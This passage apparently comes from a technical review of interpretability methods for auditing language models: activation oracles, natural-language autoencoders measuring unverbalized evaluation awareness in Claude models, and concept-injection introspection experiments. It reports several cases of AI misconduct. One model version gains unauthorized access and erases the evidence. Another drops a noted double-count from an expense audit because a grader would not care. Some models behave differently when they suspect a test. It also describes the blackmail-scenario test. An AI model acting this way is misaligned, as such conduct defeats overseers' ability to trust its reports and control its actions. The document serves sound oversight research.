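| No activation | Asks the oracle the same question but inserts nothing | The answer comes from the question and the oracle's own knowledge | The oracle recovered the text and answered from that |
| Unrelated activation | Uses an activation from text on another subject, as in Jo's neutral baseline | The tool gives this answer whatever it reads | The subject of the text prompted the answer |
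| Random vector | Inserts or steers with a vector of the same length but random direction | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect | Any realistic activation has the same effect |
| Text only | Gives a language model the full transcript and the question | This reader could have found the answer in the text | A better reader could have found it |
| Prompted invention | Has a model invent readings from the text and the output | Plausible guesses mention the theme just as often | The tool guesses too, but in a different way |
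| Same tokens, different state | Keeps the tokens at the reading position and changes the earlier text or the model | The tokens at that position explain the answer | If the earlier text changed, the tool may have recovered it |

Hu and Greenblatt's vectors from other problems are a stricter control than random vectors because they resemble real edits. The control in the last row is strongest when the whole text stays the same and only the model changes. That requires a second model, such as the one from which the suspect model was fine-tuned.

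The auditor whose NLA mentioned deception in three of ten readings could start with prompted invention, which is easy to run. The auditor would give a language model the test log, the claim that all tests passed, and a few sample NLA readings, then ask it for ten descriptions in the same style. If three of these also mentioned deception, the auditor could explain the original finding without assuming that the NLA drew on the model's internal state. If none did, the comparison would again be 3/10 against 0/10, so the auditor would need more descriptions as well as more readings.

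### Whose knowledge is the tool reporting?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied several of these controls to two forerunners of activation oracles. They call information privileged if an investigator can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. One method, LIT, trains a language model to answer questions about all the activations from one layer. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a model without extra training.

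Earlier researchers had tested LIT and Patchscopes on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this text-only copy averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes reached 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only copy scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

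They also tested text inversion directly by training a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from the activations, then having an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This method averaged 64% across the six sets of questions, again the same as LIT. The result shows that a method could score as well as LIT by recovering the text, but it does not prove that LIT works that way.

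To find questions that the text could not answer, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names. LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time, although it had never seen the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them, its accuracy fell to 3%. The answers from LIT and Patchscopes also matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and facts, both methods scored zero on every attribute.

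The zero could mean that the facts were not in the activations in a readable form. Li and colleagues also reversed the setup, training the reading model, but not the target model, on facts about the invented people. An accurate tool should then have reported none of those facts. LIT still gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but luck is unlikely to explain the higher figures. The reading model seems to have recovered the name from the activation and supplied the facts it had learned in training.

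These experiments used older methods and models with about 8 billion parameters, so the figures do not apply directly to current oracles and NLAs. The secret-word results show that newer tools can report something only the target model has learned. But a secret word is a single, strongly trained concept, which is easier to find than one fact among many about a person.

### Does a reading add anything to the transcript?

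An auditor usually has the transcript anyway, so the practical question is whether a tool improves on it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model and looks for its cause by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B incorrectly described the output of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the code. Each such experiment yields a claim with a known answer, such as the claim that renaming the parameters changes how often the error occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points.

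A language model then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features). The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Model making the prediction | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
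|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools changed 8% to 16% of Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

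In one of the losses, a plausible reading misled Opus 4.8. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of another function. The NLA readings described a list of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus 4.8 concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the readings, it had answered correctly.

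Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also counted clues in the NLA readings. At least one reading supported the proposed cause for 47% of 479 true claims and 30% of 473 false ones. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. But adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

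The finding has limits. Anyone who can run the model can test these claims directly, but auditors use internal readings mainly when they have no such test. The behaviours were also fairly simple. The claims were about causes, and an NLA might be better at showing what a model represents than why it acted. Only 3 of the 479 true claims had a reading that stated the cause outright. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, in which case a better tool would not help. Tools of the same kinds have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, an unusual concept appears in the readings but not in the prompt.

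### Readings that nobody asked for

People often defend these tools as mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. In the CHIVE test, someone had already noticed the behaviour and proposed a cause. An NLA needs no question, so its output can include something an auditor would never have thought to look for.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, Claude had answered English prompts in Russian because some of its training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the NLA readings, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. The cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts in every case, and usually in all ten.

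This weakens the claim that only the NLA could have suggested these causes. But the older models started from a description of the behaviour, which someone first had to notice. When NLA readings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 referred to a grader, there was no visible behaviour to describe. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that auditors already suspect models of reasoning about graders. That is true in general, but auditors can't use this suspicion to choose which of thousands of transcripts to examine. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for unusual readings is a legitimate use.

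A reading can help an auditor find a case even when the text alone would have supported the same hypothesis. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gained access it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. NLA readings described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. A person reading the transcript could have suspected the same, but only after picking it out from many others. The readings add less as evidence of the motive, because the NLA may have inferred it from the same visible actions.

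In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published model reports lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript. They suggest stating which findings were visible in the text and which came only from the tool. For hypotheses, an auditor could also have a language model read the same transcripts and list anything unusual, without hinting at what to look for. The auditor would then follow up an equal number of leads from the tool and from this reader, without knowing which produced each lead, and count how many from each proved correct.

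## Measuring whether Claude suspects a test: fifty readings per transcript

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness". In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, with transcripts of ordinary use as controls.

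### From fifty readings to one verdict

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and took one NLA reading of each token. A language model then graded whether each reading referred to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if at least one of its 50 readings did. Reading every token would have meant generating too much text, since each reading runs to about 500 tokens and 50 readings already total about 25,000.

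The hardest part was writing the grader's rule, which had to separate readings that refer to a benchmark or test from those that only describe the form of the task. For example, on GPQA, a set of science questions, a reading that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" counted as a hit, and one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam counted as a miss.

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems | 26% |
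| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai that users had opted in for training | Under 1% |

Anthropic reports that the model's output in the destructive-coding test never mentioned a suspicion of being tested. The study covered 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The flagged share exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the output never mentioned awareness of being tested.

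The 26% on SWE-bench may include cases where Claude recognized a famous benchmark without suspecting a safety test, since both count as hits. The NLA also started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognize the benchmark from text it recovers from the activation, even when Claude does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation. Prompted invention, the control in which a model makes up readings from the transcript, would test this directly.

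### What the any-of-fifty rule does to small errors

Suppose that the NLA and the grader together produce a false hit in a fraction f of readings, and that the readings are independent. The chance that the rule flags a transcript with nothing to find is then

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰.

| False hits per reading | Flagged with 10 readings | Flagged with 50 readings | Flagged with 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
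| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

An error rate of 0.1% per reading would explain the whole Claude Code result, and 1% would more than explain the SWE-bench result. A flagged share of 4% corresponds to about 0.8 hits per thousand readings, and 26% to about 6. The hits probably cluster within transcripts, so the true averages per reading are probably somewhat higher.

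The rule makes sense if awareness shows up at only a few tokens. If 2% of the readings from an aware transcript are hits, 50 readings would detect the awareness 64% of the time. Requiring two hits instead of one would cut false alarms from 4.9% to 0.1% if f is 0.1%, but it would also cut detection from 64% to 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of rule is arbitrary.

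A fixed number of readings also makes the result depend on the length of the response. If awareness appears at 20 of a response's tokens, 50 random readings have an 88% chance of including at least one of them when the response is 500 tokens long, but only an 18% chance when it is 5,000. An evaluation with short answers can therefore show a higher flagged share than one with long answers, even if the model is equally suspicious in both.

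### A noise floor based on two transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor, the share of transcripts that the method would flag without any real awareness. They count the evaluations with rates above 5%. But the exact 95% interval for 2 in 50 runs from 0.5% to 14%, so the true noise floor could be well above 5%.

For this reason, the count of ten evaluations is weak evidence. Suppose each evaluation also contributed 50 transcripts, so three flagged transcripts would exceed 5%. The table shows what would happen if the model were not suspicious in any of the transcripts.

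| True noise floor | Chance that one evaluation exceeds 5% | Expected number out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 4% | 32% | 5 |
| 6% | 58% | 9 |
| 10% | 89% | 14 |

If the noise floor were exactly 4%, ten or more evaluations would exceed the threshold by chance in only about one in 80 studies, but if it were 6%, which is well inside the interval, nine or ten would do so on average. The low rate on claude.ai suggests that the true floor is lower, at least for chat, but those conversations differ from coding sessions in many ways.

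Comparing an evaluation directly with the control is better than comparing it with a threshold, because the test then accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. If each had 50 transcripts, the 26% rate on SWE-bench would be 13 of 50, and Fisher's one-sided test against the control's 2 of 50 would give a p-value of 0.002. The destructive-coding result would be 8 of 50, with a p-value of 0.046, or 0.025 if that evaluation had 100 transcripts. The SWE-bench result is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while the destructive-coding result would benefit from a larger control. If the control had 20 flagged transcripts out of 500, the interval for the noise floor would narrow to about 2.5% to 6%.

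The researchers found that both Claude Code hits came from conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had probably picked up the topic. Dropping the two transcripts would leave no hits in 48, with an upper bound of 6% on the hit rate, but the same exclusion would then have to apply to the evaluation transcripts.

Ordinary use is not a perfect control either, because a model can mistake a real user for a tester. If the tool correctly detected that suspicion, the reading would be counted as noise. Real traffic can also resemble a test more closely than most coding sessions do, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a harder control, using user traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards.

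### One reading per turn

A month before the NLA study, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a version of the measurement without the any-of-fifty rule. The researchers took one reading at the start of each of the model's turns, at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another AI system plays out scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour.

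Evaluation awareness appeared in 7.6% of the audit turns, mostly unverbalized, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In the control, 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.26%) in 465 Claude Code transcripts showed awareness. The audit rate was about thirty times the control rate, and counting the ambiguous turns as hits would raise it to 17%. Anthropic had removed audits whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation, which guards against the problem with the two Claude Code hits on Opus 4.6. It also warned that real use with higher stakes might produce more spurious hits than this control did.

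The rate in the audits depends heavily on the unit counted. About 29% of conversations showed unverbalized awareness in at least one turn. More than half of full investigations, which can include several conversations, did so, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test. The control rate also depends on the number of readings. At most 7 of the 465 Claude Code transcripts (1.5%) had a hit, with about six readings each. With 50 independent readings per transcript and the same hit rate per reading, the rule would have flagged 12%. For this reason, neither figure is directly comparable with the 4% for Opus 4.6.

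### Correcting a rate for grader errors

The grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real hits that it marks as hits, and its specificity is the share of non-hits that it marks as non-hits. If a share π of the readings are real hits, the grader will mark

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

of them as hits. Solving for π gives the standard correction:

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

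If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity marks 5% of readings as hits, the estimated true rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%, and more than half of the hits are false. A negative estimate means that either the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

To check their grader, two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with it on 97%. That means five or six disagreements, but the percentage doesn't show how many were missed hits and how many were false ones. Suppose 36 of the readings were real hits and there were six disagreements. If all six were missed hits, the grader's sensitivity would be 83% and its specificity 100%. If all six were false hits, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity 96%.

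At a specificity of 97%, the 2,500 readings from Claude Code would have produced about 75 false hits, and the any-of-fifty rule would have flagged about 39 of the 50 transcripts, but it flagged only two. The grader's specificity on ordinary readings must therefore be far higher than 97%, so the hand-graded sample is a poor guide to how often it makes false hits in practice. Even a perfect score on 186 readings that were all non-hits would only have shown that the false-hit rate was below 1.6%, and the rule could still flag up to 55% of clean transcripts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean readings graded without an error.

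The Claude Code control is more useful because it tests the NLA, the grader and the rule together. The correction then applies to whole transcripts, with the noise floor in place of 1 − specificity. The table shows the corrected share of aware transcripts for the low, observed and high estimates of the noise floor. These shares do not account for sampling error in the evaluations themselves.

| Noise floor | Share of aware transcripts flagged | SWE-bench (26% observed) | Destructive coding (16% observed) |
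|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| 4% | 100% | 23% | 13% |
| 14% | 100% | 14% | 3% |
| 4% | 50% | 48% | 26% |

As the last row shows, if the method catches only half of the aware transcripts, the true share is about twice the observed one. Nobody knows the real figure because nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed. The correction also assumes that false hits are equally common in both conditions. They may be more common in evaluations, where readings often describe exam questions and a grader could mistake these descriptions for references to a benchmark. Real requests in an exam-like format, such as students' homework questions, would be a better control.

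### Steering and more realistic prompts

Evaluations and ordinary coding sessions differ in topic, length and style, so a difference in their readings could have many causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added two manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping more of the situation the same.

The first was steering, for which the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched control prompt. They added the resulting vectors to the model's activations at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Steering towards awareness raised the flagged share on all six evaluations, and steering away from awareness lowered it. The six included the exam-style tests MMLU and GPQA, on which the model voiced no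 awareness.

If steering had no effect, the six possible orders of the three conditions would be equally likely, so the predicted order would appear in all six evaluations about once in 47,000 attempts (6⁶, ignoring ties). The two opposite steering directions also serve as controls for each other, because a disturbance that merely confused the model would be unlikely to raise the share in one direction and lower it in the other.

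For the other manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One GPQA question originally asked the model to identify a compound from laboratory data and choose among four lettered options. In the new version, a user writes casually about having just run the measurement and asks which of four compounds fits. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. A sign test ignores ties, so a one-sided test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least five of the eleven shares fell (exactly five would give 1/32).

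The two results are more convincing together because each has a weakness that the other lacks. Rewriting a prompt removes exam-like wording, so the flagged share could fall because the NLA no longer recovers that wording. This doesn't explain the effect of steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged. With steering, the NLA might simply describe the vector that the researchers added, but they added no vector when they rewrote the prompts.

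The NLA might be detecting the idea of testing in the activation, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. This explanation fits all the results, and the two Claude Code conversations about designing evaluations are examples of it. To rule out this explanation, an auditor would need prompts that mention evaluation but give the model good reason to believe it is in ordinary use.

### The blackmail test

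In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. It was the only one of the 16 evaluations in which Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On this test, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than a grader of the visible text did.

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. The responses are several thousand tokens long, and the model voices its suspicion in only a small part of each. If that part makes up 1% of a response, 50 random readings will all miss it 61% of the time. But readings at tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention a test either, so taking more readings would not necessarily solve the problem. Zeros elsewhere may therefore not mean that the model was unaware, because here the method missed awareness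 stated in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but cannot show how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A flagged share of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it recognizes 20% of tests.

### A model trained to mark suspected tests

Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested can give a very different result from waiting for it to mention a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. As the earlier objections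 to self-report suggest, the answer to a later question doesn't show what the model recognized while it was responding.

The study that cites these figures tried to create cases with known answers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol then labels each response. The table shows how often it appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, with and without a statement about the setting.

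| Prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, an exam with multiple-choice questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

(The column headings paraphrase the statements.) The prompts in the last column mention evaluation, but the symbol still almost disappears, so the label follows what the model has been led to believe better than it follows the topic. Real conversations in WildChat can also set off suspicion, which matters for any noise floor based on ordinary use.

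The researchers used the label to test three kinds of tool on four sets of prompts. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, reached a median AUROC of 0.66 in their best setting. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into scores for words, reached 0.72 when the researchers compared its scores for words about evaluation and deployment. Activation oracles reached 0.63, and the original model without oracle training reached 0.58, also in its best setting. On one set of prompts, designed to trigger evaluation awareness, all three tools scored close to chance.

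A text cue explains some of the apparent successes. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, each prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. One probe scored 0.93 on BBH and close to 0.5 on the other three sets. An auditor who tested it only on BBH might have concluded that it detected evaluation awareness.

Another limit of the label is that the model is a better stand-in for recognizing exams than for suspecting a staged safety scenario. Across 3,176 prompts, the label appeared more often where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less often where it had remarked on the intent behind a request (−0.09). In a set of scenarios similar to the blackmail test, the label appeared in 0.2% of responses, and in only 0.4% when the prompt included a statement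 that this was an evaluation.

The study did not test NLAs, but researchers could use its model to get the figures missing for Opus 4.6. The any-of-fifty rule's hit rate on responses with the symbol would be the method's sensitivity, and its hit rate on responses without the symbol would be the noise floor. The readings would have to come from before the symbol, because an NLA could otherwise report the symbol itself. Prompts that state there is no evaluation would show whether an NLA produces hits just because the topic comes up.

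### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes their rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant. It adds that the models do not always verbalize either.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a different use of NLAs. An AI investigator read transcripts that monitoring systems had flagged as concerning and looked for differences between the NLA readings and the visible text. The first theme it listed was that the model represented its task as a graded evaluation. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that it might count the same receipt twice in an expense audit. In its visible reasoning, it planned to note the overlap. The NLA readings at those tokens suggested that a grader probably wouldn't care, and the final answer gave the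 double-counted total without the note.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports similar themes, including cases where the model appeared to recognize a test and either behaved well or took the forbidden action anyway. An auditor therefore can't assume from a hit which way the suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

These two investigations give examples and themes but no rates. Their transcripts also came from a search for concerning behaviour, so they cannot show how often the same investigator would find talk of graders in ordinary work. Anthropic could estimate that by mixing in unflagged transcripts without telling the investigator which were which, then comparing how often it reported the theme in each group.

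## Asking a model about an injected concept: 20% detection and no false alarms in 100 trials

Nobody could check the NLA readings against what Claude Opus 4.6 believed. Researchers can avoid this problem by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model about it. The tool is then the model's own report, and the researchers know the right answer on every trial. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2025, that tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models this way.

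### How to inject a concept

To make a vector for the word "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Much of that activation has nothing to do with bread, so Lindsey subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The software then multiplied the remaining vector v by a strength α and added it to the model's activations h at the same layer:

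h′ = h + αv

The injection started just before the question and continued while the model wrote its reply. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent and answered yes before naming the concept. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and changed its answer. This counted as a miss because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies.

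*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used 50 words, four injection strengths and layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for every combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strength 2 and a layer about two thirds of the way up, where it detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never reported one.

### Why a low hit rate can be strong evidence

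A detector that misses four out of five injections is not much use for finding them all. But with no false positives in 100 trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the false-positive rate. If the detection rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 3%, a hit is almost seven times as likely with an injection as without one. For ten hits in 50 trials with an injection and none in 100 without, Fisher's one-sided p-value is about 0.000009.

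A miss is much weaker evidence than a hit, because misses occur in 80% of injected trials and at least 97% of controls. If half of the trials contain an injection, a hit raises the probability of injection from 50% to at least 87%, while a miss lowers it only to about 45%.

A higher hit rate can be weaker evidence if false alarms rise too. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. It said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one, so a yes was only about twice as likely with an injection. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection hinted at the concept.

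### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two conditions apart from how willing the observer is to say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the observer receives an amount of evidence on each trial, drawn at random from a bell curve. A signal, here the injection, shifts the curve towards higher values, and the observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

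The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With hit rate H and false-positive rate F,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

With zero false alarms, d′ has no finite value because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction counts half a false alarm, which makes F 0.5% and z(F) −2.58. For Opus 4.1, d′ is then −0.84 + 2.58, or about 1.7, and the criterion c is also about 1.7. A positive c indicates a bias toward answering no. With the same d′ and c = 0, the model would report 81% of injections and raise a false alarm on 19% of controls.

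The d′ of 1.7 depends heavily on the number of control trials. If there had been no false alarms in 1,000 control trials, the same correction would have given a d′ of 2.4. If the true false-positive rate were 3%, d′ would be about 1.0.

The distinction matters when researchers change the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey injected 500 concepts into Gemma-3-27B. They also removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, because they suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. In this table, a yes counts whether or not the model named the concept.

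| Version of Gemma-3-27B | Yes with injection | Yes without | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% | About 0 | 0.2 |
| After training | 10.8% | 0.0% | Depends on the number of controls | Depends on the number of controls |
| After training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The untrained version reported far more injections than the trained one, but it could not distinguish them from controls. Macar and colleagues conclude from the last row that refusal training suppresses true detection. The rates alone do not show whether removing the direction made the model more sensitive. If the trained model's true false-positive rate is 0.12%, its d′ is also 1.8, and removing the direction only made it more likely to say yes. Ruling this out would take about 2,600 control trials without a false positive.

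### Does any disturbance make the model say yes?

Trials without an injection can reveal a model that always says yes, but not one that says yes whenever something disturbs its activations. To check for this second problem, researchers inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, or inject random vectors while asking the original question.

Lindsey asked 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. But counting answers can miss a bias toward yes. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by four points relative to "no". If "no" was ahead by ten points, the probability of a yes rises from 0.005% to 0.2%, too small a change to notice in a few hundred trials. If "no" was ahead by four, it rises from 2% to 50%.

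Comparing the scores themselves avoids this. *Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) describes a small test on open models. Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model always denied an injection when it was not steered, but sometimes reported one when it was. Macar and colleagues note that Godet found a similar shift towards "yes" on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured the shift towards "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B. Before injection, "no" led "yes" by 3.96 points on the detection question. A strong injection at the first layer raised the relative score for "yes" by 3.19 points on that question and by 3.22 points on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. In this model, the shift towards "yes" was therefore not evidence of detection.

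The same model did well on a task where saying yes could not help. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into the tokens of one, and asked which sentence it was. At the best setting it was right 88% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected at later layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found above-chance accuracy on a similar ten-way task in three models. Writing the concept word into the text instead of injecting it did not have the same effect, so the models were not simply pointing to an odd word.

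#### Questions in the same format

The result is less clear-cut for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 controls and Llama 50, so their true false-positive rates could be as high as 10% and 6%.

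Most ordinary factual questions showed no bias toward yes. Lederman and Mahowald then wrote absurd questions in the same format as the detection prompt, including the statement that half of the trials were controls. With an injection at one setting, Qwen said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it had hands it could feel, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. It said yes more often to the real detection question than to either absurd question, so the bias explains only part of the effect at this setting.

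At many other layers, the models answered yes just as often when asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, shown in a transcript. Detection at those layers is therefore not good evidence of introspection. At some layers there was a large gap between the two questions, but Lederman and Mahowald withdrew their original interpretation of it as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. The question about the other model had come in a much longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also answered yes much less often at early layers.

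#### Random vectors

In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 did not report injections of random vectors until the vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the best strength. Even then, it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This is evidence that the size of a disturbance does not by itself determine whether the model says yes.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, objects that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so a fair random control should have the same effect on the model's later processing as the concept vector. Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, but fully matched these effects in only one. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an intervention, the models' reports distinguished the two no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007).

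The null result is convincing for these models because Ferrara included positive controls. A classifier could detect the interventions from the activations with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength. A model trained to report interventions correctly reported all 100 and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Its d′ was 5.15, the highest value that 100 trials of each kind can give with the usual correction. But the result covers only eight models and the interventions Ferrara tried, so it doesn't refute findings from other models or tasks, such as the ten-sentence test.

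Macar and colleagues give another argument against a simple yes bias. If concept vectors worked only because they pointed towards "yes", reversing a vector should push the model towards "no". For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single direction for "yes" cannot explain this, although it may account for some of the other detections.

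*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate, but asks whether the model represents the irregularity as a fact about its own state or only notices that something is irregular. Hit rates and d′ can't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict more reports on injected trials.

### Why the right name is harder to get by bias

A model that tends to say yes still has to name the right word. If it always said yes and guessed at random from Lindsey's 50 words, it would score 2%, well below 20%. Real models guess worse than that. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names were "apple", which was not one of Lindsey's words.

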